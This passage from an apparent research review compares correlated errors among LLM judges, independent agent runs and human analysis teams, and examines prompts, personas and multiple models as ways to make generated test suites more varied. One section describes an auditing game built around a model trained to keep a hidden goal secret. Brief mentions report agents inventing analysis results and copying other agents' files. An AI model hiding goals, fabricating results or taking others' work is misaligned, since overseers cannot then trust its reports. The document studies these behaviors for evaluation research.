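Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, using 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. Its main panel was five open models with two answer formats each, and it also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to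 check product descriptions. All three studies calculated the correlation between judges' errors and applied the formula above.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 companies | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| 5 open models, 2 formats each | 0.21 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 7 models, 3 prompts each | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

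In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

Model family explains less of this overlap than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same company were only 0.047 more correlated than those of models from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Scarinci and colleagues report a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but each of their families was a single model with three prompts, so the 0.53 measures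 how closely a model agrees with itself when the prompt changes. In a similar comparison by Hossain and colleagues, judges based on the same model were 0.078 less correlated than judges based on different models on one dataset, and 0.19 more correlated on another.

Similar ability may contribute more to correlated errors than a shared developer does. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, 0.40 among three Gemini models, and only 0.07 between a leading model and an open one. Adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the three leading models from different companies had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, because weaker judges also make more errors.

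People seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.16 to 0.08. But the annotators' majority defined the correct answers, so an error that most of them made would not have been counted.

The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random variation, and it is an imperfect guide to accuracy. The 21 judges that Scarinci and colleagues used were worth only about 2.6 independent judges, but their majority agreed with the reference labels 95.0% of the time, about three percentage points more than the best single judge. The number can also rise when the evidence gets worse. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that a group of judges with the same position bias (a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears) often supported wrong answers. The average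 correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority had become less reliable. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, and an average can hide a group of judges that fail together.

### From judges to scenario writers

These results apply to scenario generators only by analogy. Judges answer the same question about the same item, and a reference label shows which of them were wrong. Generators write different scenarios, so there are no matching answers to compare, and nobody knows the true rate of most behaviors. Writing a scenario is also more open-ended than choosing among two or three labels, so generators can differ more from one another but can also leave more out.

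Kohli's 0.39 is the correlation between two judges' errors on the same item, while the 0.04 in the invented example is the correlation between two scenarios from the same generator. Kohli's figure is closer to a correlation between the biases of different generators, which the calculation for five generators assumed to be zero. If that correlation were 0.39, the five would be worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.39), or about 2 independent generators, and the standard error would be 7.3 points instead of 4.7. The judge studies are a reason to take a correlation between generators seriously, but they did not measure it.

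A bias shared by every generator would be even harder to deal with. The model Zhu and colleagues use defines each judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average, so an error shared by the whole panel becomes part of the score. Comparing generators only with one another has the same limitation.

### What text-diversity measures detect

Since the correlation between writers is hard to measure, researchers may instead measure how varied the text of the scenarios is. For example, a hypothetical suite has 1,000 scenarios about hidden mistakes, spread evenly over 20 industries. In every scenario, the user asks directly about the mistake, and the judge counts any short answer as concealment. The table shows how this suite would probably score on four common measures.

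| Measure | Calculation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate count | Number of scenarios with nearly the same wording | Close to zero |
| Embedding distance | Average distance between numerical representations of the texts | Fairly large, because tasks and settings differ |
| Entropy | −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of scenarios in each industry | 4.3 bits, the maximum for 20 industries |
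| Diversity rating | A judge model's opinion of how varied the scenarios are | High |

A terse but honest model would fail throughout this suite. A better scoring rule would remove that error without changing the scenarios' text, so no measure based only on that text could detect the difference. A careful judge model might detect that every user asks the same question, particularly if its instructions mention how users behave, but it would have to distinguish the similarities that matter from those that don't.

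These measures can also penalize useful variation. If two versions of a scenario differ only in whether the user asks about the mistake, a filter might delete one as a near-duplicate, but researchers need both to see whether the question causes the concealment.

More sophisticated measures can find subtler repetition. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) has a language model read a set of texts one after another and measures how surprising the last one is to the model. If the texts follow a pattern, the model learns it and the surprise falls. The result is multiplied by a measure of how plausible each text is on its own, so that random noise doesn't count as diverse. On sets of five short texts that people had written to be varied or repetitive, this score told the two kinds apart with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for an embedding measure.

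The score also fell at every stage of the training that turned one base model, OLMo-2-7B, into an assistant. The models that write suites have usually had similar training, which is a reason to check generated suites for repetition. But Khoriaty and colleagues point out that responses can be diverse by their measure and still "fail uniformly".

YS, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, used embeddings to check for redundant scenarios, a narrower task that embeddings are suited to. They built 160 workplace scenarios that test whether AI agents give information to the right colleagues and keep secrets from the others. People prepared the seeds, GPT-5.2 wrote the scenarios and then checked and corrected them, and people reviewed the results. The embedding analysis showed little redundancy within or between the eight industries. This is good evidence that the model did not keep writing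 the same scenario, but another author's scenarios might still give different results.

GPT-5.2 also scored the agents' conversations. YS and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore 360 of them, and the two models' rankings of the tested models and methods correlated at 0.92. Both judges read conversations from the same scenarios, so their agreement supports the scoring but does not test the choice of situations.

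Diversity measures can still help estimate an effective number, because they identify near-duplicates that a clustered standard error should group together. That improves the estimate of how much information one generator's scenarios contain about that generator's version of the test. To estimate *B*, researchers need to have several authors write suites for the same hypothesis and then run all the suites on the same target.

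## Comparing separate model runs with separate human teams

Separate runs of a model, each without access to the others, would be a cheap replacement for human teams if the runs differed from one another as separate human teams do. The closest direct tests come from data analysis, where researchers have given AI agents questions and datasets that many human teams had already worked on.

### Many teams with one dataset

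In a many-analyst study, every team receives the same data and question but chooses its own method of analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly triple the odds).

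Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams all used the same international survey data, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The differences in method that the coordinators could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation. In finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market works. The variation between the teams' estimates was about as large as the sampling error in a single team's estimate. That project took 27 person-years of work.

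An analyst's choices, such as which variables to use and which cases to exclude, act like the design effect *u* in the earlier equation, because collecting more data does not remove their influence on the result.

### Runs that disagree as much as teams do

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including the soccer data. The agents used four models and five personas (attitudes the prompt told the model to adopt). Agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity, but each chose its own variables, exclusions and statistical methods. In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results or recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, audit every transcript, and it accepted 3,303 runs as valid.

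Even the valid runs disagreed, sometimes about the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most skeptical persona and the one most eager for confirmation. However, the prompt for the eager persona explicitly encouraged the agent to search for favorable results, and the auditor rejected 57% of its runs, compared with 23% for the neutral persona. When the prompt merely described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, the difference was modest. The gap of 34 to 66 points therefore shows how far instructions can push a model, rather than how much runs differ when each is trying to get the right answer.

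Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, compared agents with people more closely. Among the 42 teams in the immigration study whose position on immigration was known, those in favor of it tended to report more positive effects on welfare support. The average gap between the two camps was 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The researchers gave 20 agents a short statement of pro-immigration beliefs and 20 others an opposing one, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap.

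Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. The agents' logs show that the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents chose what to try next. The gap widened further when they chose which result to report. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the groups' results still differed by 0.008.

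This is good evidence that model runs can reproduce a systematic difference between human teams. But the researchers knew which difference to reproduce and wrote the two personas to match. A design team is most useful when it differs from the others in a way nobody thought to request. A gap between two averages also doesn't show whether the agents within each group varied as much as the human teams did.

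### Twenty teams and forty runs

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question without assigning personas in their main comparison. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. For every statistical model that a team or agent fitted, they recorded 174 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether it included a certain country. The similarity of two models is the number of choices they share divided by the number in either one, so it runs from 0 to 1.

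| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted in total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Typical similarity within the group | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Typical similarity to the human teams' models | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Largest set of identical models | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Models with a significant negative effect | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Models with a significant positive effect | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

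Claude Code tried about three times as many models as the human teams, and its models were as varied as theirs. This is the strongest result in favor of substitution, because the runs had no instructions to differ. Codex fitted about as many models as the human teams, but its models were much more alike. The distribution of Claude Code's estimates did not differ significantly from that of the human teams for four of seven outcomes, and the same was true of Codex for five of seven, although a comparison with only 20 teams could miss moderate differences.

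Claude Code's runs add less than the number of models suggests, because many of the models were repeated checks on one preferred analysis. Claude Code also found far fewer significant positive effects than the human teams did. About a fifth of the human teams' models showed such an effect, which someone who saw only Claude Code's 1,058 estimates would be unlikely to guess.

In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate hardly moved, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The two experiments measured different things, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the 72% result. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models that each run fitted, so their figure leaves out any bias in choosing which one to report. They also compared the biased agents with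 neutral ones, not with agents of the opposite belief.

Another prompt told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates barely changed. Codex's supportive runs rose only from 3 to 5. The agents often left out an explicit rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A prompt can therefore change the conclusion in nearly all of a model's runs even when the underlying results stay varied, much as a scoring rule can bias every scenario in a suite.

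### A method that none of 150 agents used

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) adapted the finance study for 150 Claude agents. The agents tested six similar hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one American fund. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

The agents' estimates differed substantially. Gao and Xiao found that the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, was between 0.6 and 15 times the typical agent's standard error, depending on the hypothesis. It was more than three times the standard error for four of the six hypotheses. By this measure alone, separate runs look at least as varied as separate teams.

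All 150 agents estimated the change over time by fitting a trend line. None used a method based on relative changes, which 58% of teams in the human study had used. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they asked for an average change per year, which suggests a trend line. But the agents could have interpreted that request differently, and more runs of the same kind would probably not have produced the missing method.

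The choices the agents made depended heavily on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, which measures how well past price changes predict later ones. All the agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 used a variance ratio, which compares price variation over different lengths of time. Two human teams from one university might have similar habits, but 50 human teams would be unlikely to make the same choice unless the field had settled on it.

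*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) ran Codex 100 times on the soccer data with small changes to the task, such as extra irrelevant variables or a leading statement before the question. Codex rated each of its answers from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and three data scientists rated the 29 original human reports on the same scale. The overall verdicts were similar, with 86% of agent runs and 76% of human reports above 50. But the agent ratings formed two tight clusters, around 40 and 70, while the human ratings were spread more evenly.

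The clusters suggest that the agents mostly followed one of two lines of reasoning. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents rated themselves while outside raters scored the human reports. The researchers also averaged three ratings for each human report, which could have hidden a gap between two clusters by producing scores that fall between them.

### The spread of answers and the range of approaches

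These results conflict less than they seem to, because some measure how far apart the estimates are and others measure how many different approaches the runs or teams tried. Separate model runs can produce estimates as spread out as those of human teams while trying far fewer approaches.

The finance hypothesis about trading volume shows how. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Suppose a fraction *p* of the agents choose one measure, the rest choose the other, and the two measures give results that differ by *g*. The standard deviation due to this choice is

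*s* = *g* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *g* is 10.7 percentage points. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares. If all the others used dollars, *s* is about 5.2 points. In a smaller experiment with Codex, 34 of 35 agents counted shares, which makes *s* about 1.8 points. The Claude agents look three times as diverse by this measure, but both groups used the same two approaches in different proportions. A hundred runs split evenly between two methods could easily have a larger spread than a hundred teams using ten methods with similar results.

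The spread among one model's runs is part of *v*, the variation within a source. An approach that the model never takes contributes to *b*, the bias common to everything from that source. One model's runs can therefore vary widely and still share a large bias.

For *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyze published studies five times each. Human analysts had already produced independent reanalyses of 82 of these studies. The range of the model's estimates for each paper generally followed a pattern similar to the human range. But the model's average estimates correlated at only 0.11 with the human averages, compared with 0.46 with the originally published effects.

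So the model's results varied in a similar way to the analysts' results, but around different values. Holtdirk and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the human analysts were free to choose their own methods, while the model's instructions may have kept it closer to the original paper. Also, with 82 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the weaker correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.32. Still, if a project needs reanalyses that do not follow the original authors, five runs of this model would be a poor replacement for five of these analysts.

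### How much of the human range the runs covered

Other evidence suggests that agents can cover most human approaches, at least in some settings. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 statistical models that their agents had tried on the immigration data and that had passed review. About 80% of the analyses that human teams reported used methods that also appeared in this collection. However, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) point out in *ForkSCOPE* that the agents' instructions included examples that varied along seven kinds of analytical choice, so a person had already identified much of what could vary.

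The human reports also included more extreme results than the agents' analyses would predict. If the reports had been random draws from those analyses, about 5% would have fallen among the most extreme 5% of results, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues attribute this to people selectively reporting striking findings, but the excess is also consistent with people using approaches that the agents rarely or never tried, including some in the 20% without a match.

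Balaji and colleagues mapped the decisions in 204 of the soccer analyses that Bertran and colleagues generated, working from the agents' code instead of a prepared list of choices. They then rebuilt the map with 19 human analyses included. The two maps were similar, scoring 0.87 for individual choices and 0.76 for the questions those choices answered, on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Balaji and colleagues consider this a promising sign that agents' and people's analyses involve much the same decisions. But the human analyses made up less than a tenth of the total, so they could hardly have changed the map much. The index also compares how two maps group the same items, which makes it a poor way to detect a choice that only people made.

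In the immigration data, models from Claude Code and Codex had a typical similarity score of 0.55 to each other, higher than either agent's similarity to the human models. The two agents come from competing companies, so some of their differences from people are probably common to current AI agents in general. For example, 25% of the human teams included Eastern European countries, but only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs did.

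The agents' plans also included a check that none of the 20 human teams' plans mentioned. Claude Code's plans in 90% of runs, and Codex's in 25%, called for repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, to see whether a single country was driving the result. The agents' range was therefore narrower than the human teams' in some respects and wider in others, which is an argument for using both.

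Leaving out one approach can change a conclusion. Gao and Xiao also had a model list the defensible ways of analyzing each of ten published papers and then run many combinations of them. A model from another company repeated the process independently. For one paper, the first model required a control for trends that already differed between groups, and 10% of its analyses supported the published finding. The figure was 46% for the second model, which never proposed that control. Nothing in either set of results indicated that an approach was missing.

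Runs can also differ because some of them are wrong. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) found that human experts did better on average than a leading model, and varied less, on one data-analysis task that required writing code. An analysis that differs because it is wrong adds to the spread without testing the hypothesis in a useful new way. The studies of agents therefore needed auditors, although an auditor may also reject a valid but unfamiliar approach.

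### Runs that see one another's work

After the agents in the finance experiment submitted their first analyses, Gao and Xiao gave each one written reviews from other AI agents and asked it to revise its work. Many did so, and 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same.

The researchers then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports. Among agents whose measures converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents agreed on whom to copy rather than on what was correct, and the switches between measures also suggest copying. For the volume hypothesis, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the agents should have moved toward it.

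Agreement among such runs is therefore weak evidence. The same danger arises before any deliberate sharing, because agents in early trials found and copied other agents' files until the researchers isolated them. Separate runs can act as separate design teams only if agents cannot copy one another's files.

### Research ideas from people and models

Proposing a research idea resembles designing a test more than choosing a statistical method does. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each published paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, then classified the human and model ideas by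 the gap in knowledge they addressed and the kind of method they proposed. The researchers checked a sample of the labels and mostly agreed with them.

| | Human ideas | Ideas from the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across seven kinds of motivation | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
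| Evenness across seven kinds of method | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

The evenness score is the entropy of the categories divided by its maximum, so it equals 1 when all seven are equally common. Every model's ideas were spread less evenly than the human authors' on both counts, and every model favored the same kinds of idea. Using several of these models together would therefore have left much of the difference.

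The individual ideas were often good. On a 0 to 3 scale of how precisely an idea identified the problem to solve, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers 2.56. A reviewer reading the model's proposals one at a time would have had little reason to suspect that the whole set was narrow.

The experiment's design may explain some of the gap. The prompt asked models to find gaps across several papers, which encourages proposals that connect them. The human authors had read far more than eight abstracts and had often worked on a problem for years before publishing. The human ideas also came from thousands of different research groups, while each model produced its ideas alone. But this last difference is the one that matters for substitution, because a single model would be doing the work of many groups.

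### Pooling runs to find a hidden goal

Runs don't need to be fully independent to be useful for discovery. In 2025, Anthropic tested an AI investigator on an auditing game that the company had earlier given to human research teams. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden goal and to keep it secret, and the task was to find that goal. The investigator could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings.

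A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it became fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If *k* runs succeeded independently, and the combining agent always recognized a correct answer, the success rate would be

*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.13)ᵏ

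This gives 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The pooled system therefore did about as well as four independent investigators would have if every correct answer were recognized. Additional runs presumably added less because they tended to fail together or because the combining agent overlooked some correct answers.

Pooling works here because one correct finding is enough. Once an investigator proposes the right goal, researchers can check it, and the wrong guesses from other runs do little harm beyond the time spent on them. Similarly, as noted earlier, a single authentic transcript can show that a behavior occurs. If all the investigators had reported that nothing was wrong, having many of them would have been much less reassuring, because they could all have missed the same thing.

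A related agent built tests for behaviors that researchers described, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. If the failures had been spread randomly across behaviors, two runs on the same behavior would both have failed about 1.4% of the time. But the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors, so a second run would often have failed on the same ones.

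The auditing game is an imperfect test of whether model runs can replace human teams, because Anthropic used it both to develop the investigator and to measure its success. The 42% success rate may therefore overstate how well the investigator would find other hidden goals. Anthropic also notes that its agents sometimes struggle in ways that people would not, such as losing track of what they have learned during a long investigation.

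### From analyzing data to designing scenarios

Designing a scenario is more open-ended than choosing how to analyze data. An analyst starts with a fixed set of variables and well-known statistical methods, so an agent can find many of the choices that people make by working through the options. A scenario designer has to decide what counts as the behavior, invent a situation in which it might occur and say how to score it, without a dataset to limit these decisions or help identify a missing one. The overlap between generated and human scenarios may therefore be lower than the 80% found on the immigration data. On the other hand, a model's output might vary more when it is free to invent situations than when it is confined to a dataset, and the study of research ideas covers only part of what a designer does.

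The direct test would be to repeat Landy and colleagues' experiment with separate model runs in place of the 15 teams, but no published study appears to have done so. Researchers could give each run the same neutral questions, test the materials it produces on people from the same population, and compare them with the human teams' designs. They would need to compare the average effect and the kinds of measure as well as the spread, since the data-analysis studies show that a similar spread can hide missing approaches. They would also need new hypotheses, because current models may have learned about the original ones, including the flaw in the prejudice questionnaire, from the published paper.

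## Widening the variation with prompts, personas and several models

Researchers who can't recruit separate teams can still try to make a generated suite less uniform. Changing the prompt takes almost no work. Adding personas takes slightly more, using models from several companies takes more again, and using real records usually takes the most. These methods act on different parts of the process, so they remove different shared errors.

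Variety helps only if the new scenarios differ in whatever the shared error depends on, such as whether the user asks about the mistake. Most of the measurements below come from experiments on product ideas, slogans and metaphors, so they show how to get more distinct ideas from a model, but not whether those ideas would make better tests.

### Prompts that spread ideas out

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) distinguish two reasons why a model's ideas resemble one another. Different sessions tend to start from the same place because they all draw on one model, whereas each person starts from their own experience. Within a session, early ideas constrain later ones, which psychologists call fixation.

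In one experiment, 99 people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time. A model then sorted the ideas by context, psychological need and type of product, which allowed 810 combinations. The people covered 208 combinations and the GPT-4o sessions covered 89. The main difference was in the first ideas, which were much more alike across sessions than across people. People's more varied wording can't explain the gap, because the categories depend on content. Fixation can't explain it either, because people and sessions both added about one new category per idea.

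A draft-and-revise prompt reduces the fixation that still limits how much a session can contribute. The model writes ten short titles, revises them to be bolder and more distinct, and then describes each idea in full. With 83 participants or sessions per group, this raised the number of combinations the model covered from 85 to 152. A similar procedure did not help people, who covered 196 combinations working normally and 184 with the procedure.

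Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared more remedies on a similar task, inventing products under $50 for college students. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of ideas, so higher scores mean more varied ideas. GPT-4o generated the ideas except where noted in the table.

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
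|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| Random personas | 0.757 |
| Best single model without special prompting (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.756 |
| New solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints, such as folding flat | 0.735 |
| Draft and revise | 0.698 |
| Many ideas per session | 0.679 |
| Ideas that the model made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
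| One idea per session | 0.452 |

Running a new session for every idea gave the least varied ideas of all, although it looks like the closest imitation of separate teams because no session can see another's work. Without a record of its earlier ideas, the model keeps returning to the same few. Someone who wants 100 scenarios about hidden mistakes should therefore ask for long lists instead of sending the same request 100 times. Asking for bolder ideas also backfired, because the results were bold in a narrow range of ways. The model added similar features, particularly scents, to many of the products.

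Planning the variety in advance is more effective. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had a model propose five broad directions for a task and then write an equal number of responses in each. They also tried telling the model to make each response stand out from others it might give. They tested three models on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 responses per set.

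The instruction to stand out increased the average distance between responses by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost. Together with the five directions, it increased the distance by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the combination used 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain prompt. Generating a first set of responses and then showing the model three of them to avoid increased the distance nearly as much but used 3.7 times as many tokens. Automatic quality scores did not fall. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that embeddings can miss distinctions that matter to people.

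In a suite about hidden mistakes, the five directions might include a user who asks about the mistake, a user who never asks, and a log file that the assistant could alter. This variety would remove the error caused by always asking directly. But the suite will have no scenarios for a direction the model doesn't propose, and it will still look well balanced.

### Personas

Personas give sessions different starting points. Deng and colleagues gave each of 99 sessions a different character drawn at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. These sessions covered 208 combinations, the same number as the 99 people did. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs, who might seem better suited to the task, covered only 164. Personas seem to work by making each session draw on a different part of the model's knowledge, and fitness entrepreneurs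 are too similar to one another to do that.

The ordinary personas made fixation worse. Sessions with them added 0.88 new categories per idea, compared with 1.02 without, presumably because the persona stays in the context throughout the session. Adding the draft-and-revise prompt raised the rate to 1.07. With 83 sessions, the two methods together reached 240 combinations, 22% more than people did.

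This is the best result for prompting so far, but it doesn't show that the sessions produced everything the people did. The 83 people's ideas covered all 28 categories, and the sessions' 830 ideas covered 27. The need for such methods may also be growing. Without personas, the first ideas from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7 categories on average, and those from ten sessions with the newer GPT-5.6-sol covered only 4.2, compared with 14.3 for the first ideas from ten people.

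Personas don't always make ideas more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed a 2024 experiment by Boussioux and colleagues, in which GPT-4 proposed business ideas for reusing materials. In all four comparisons, ideas written with random personas were more alike than ideas written without them. In their own work, Terwiesch and colleagues tried more eccentric characters, including Martians, which moved the ideas into regions that people had rarely explored, but the ideas still clustered there.

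A persona can also change the subject of a text without changing its design. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues had models write harmful comments for testing content filters. A model invented each simulated commenter's background and interests, but the commenter's trolling strategy was one of six taken from earlier research. The variety of harmful content, measured by entropy, rose for all three generators (from 2.25 to 2.70 for Llama 3.1), and repetition fell.

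In one example, two commenters replied to a discussion about the usernames of Korean pop stars. The one interested in military history compared the names to those of North Korean hackers. The theme of that comment came from the persona, while the kind of harm it did came from the strategy of shocking people. The main comparison introduced backgrounds and strategies at the same time, so some of the gain in variety may have come from the list of strategies rather than the personas.

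In a test suite, it therefore matters whether the persona is given to the simulated user or to the scenario's author. Making the simulated user a night-shift nurse will move the scenario to a hospital, but the nurse may still ask directly whether the assistant has made a mistake. Giving the author a persona might change more. An accident investigator could look for altered records, while a customer who was once misled could look for important facts the assistant omitted. Researchers could have each author propose a measure and a scoring rule before writing a scenario, then count the different proposals. If fifty personas all produce the same measure, they have changed only the scenarios' surface details. Even when personas change the results, as they did in the immigration data, the changes may only reflect differences that someone wrote into the personas.

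### Several generator models

A suite from several companies' models should be less vulnerable to the habits of any one of them. The four-company pool in the table scored 0.763, close to the students' 0.773 and only slightly above the best single model. But its four models averaged 0.736 on their own, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained more by pooling. In a pool with 25 ideas from each model, 24% of pairs come from the same model and 76% from different ones. If *x* is the average distance between ideas from different models, then

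0.763 = 0.24 × 0.736 + 0.76 × *x*

which gives *x* ≈ 0.77. By this measure, ideas from two different models were as far apart as ideas from two students.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found much more overlap. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same expressions to describe a line of phone cases.

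For each request, the researchers also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if the models have similar training.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a reanalysis from September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue that these figures have no fair baseline. The original researchers compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that. The reanalysis instead used pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing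 it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level the original researchers treated as a sign of convergence. In the original results, about 61% exceeded that level. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but the share is two to three times the baseline, not hundreds of times.

The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about

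25 × (1 − (24/25)⁵⁰) ≈ 22

models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody has measured what 25 independent human authors would produce. Part of the dispute is about wording. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the unrelated answers only a reference for the scale of similarity, and they treat changes in training as one remedy among several. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a version with stronger conclusions about training.

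The reanalysis doesn't show that models are diverse. When 15 models from three companies each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original study's models. People may favor rivers too, since the comparison is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Human design teams also converge (23 of 45 measured cheating), so a dominant idea doesn't by itself show that models are worse. But if most models favor the same scenario, adding more of them won't stop it from dominating.

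The less common metaphors came mostly from five models that often answered with a list. Of the 37 metaphors in the sample, 26 appeared only in answers that gave several. Researchers may therefore find more unusual scenarios by asking each model for a list than by adding another model.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five rewordings of the request on 12 topics. The most effective told every model to be a poet known for startling images. With this prompt, a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings occupy rose from 44 to 120, and the most common idea's share of the answers that a model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. These results are less encouraging than those of the fitness experiment, possibly because every session received the same persona, which can move all the sessions away from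 a cliché but doesn't give them different starting points.

### When results survive a change of generator

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues tested 49 models on emotional support, using scenarios on seven topics, including loneliness and grief. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four topics, and GPT-5.4 wrote those for the other three. The characteristic differences between model families appeared across all seven topics, and so in both writers' scenarios. But each topic had only one writer, so the study cannot separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the topic. To do that, both models would have had to write scenarios for every topic.

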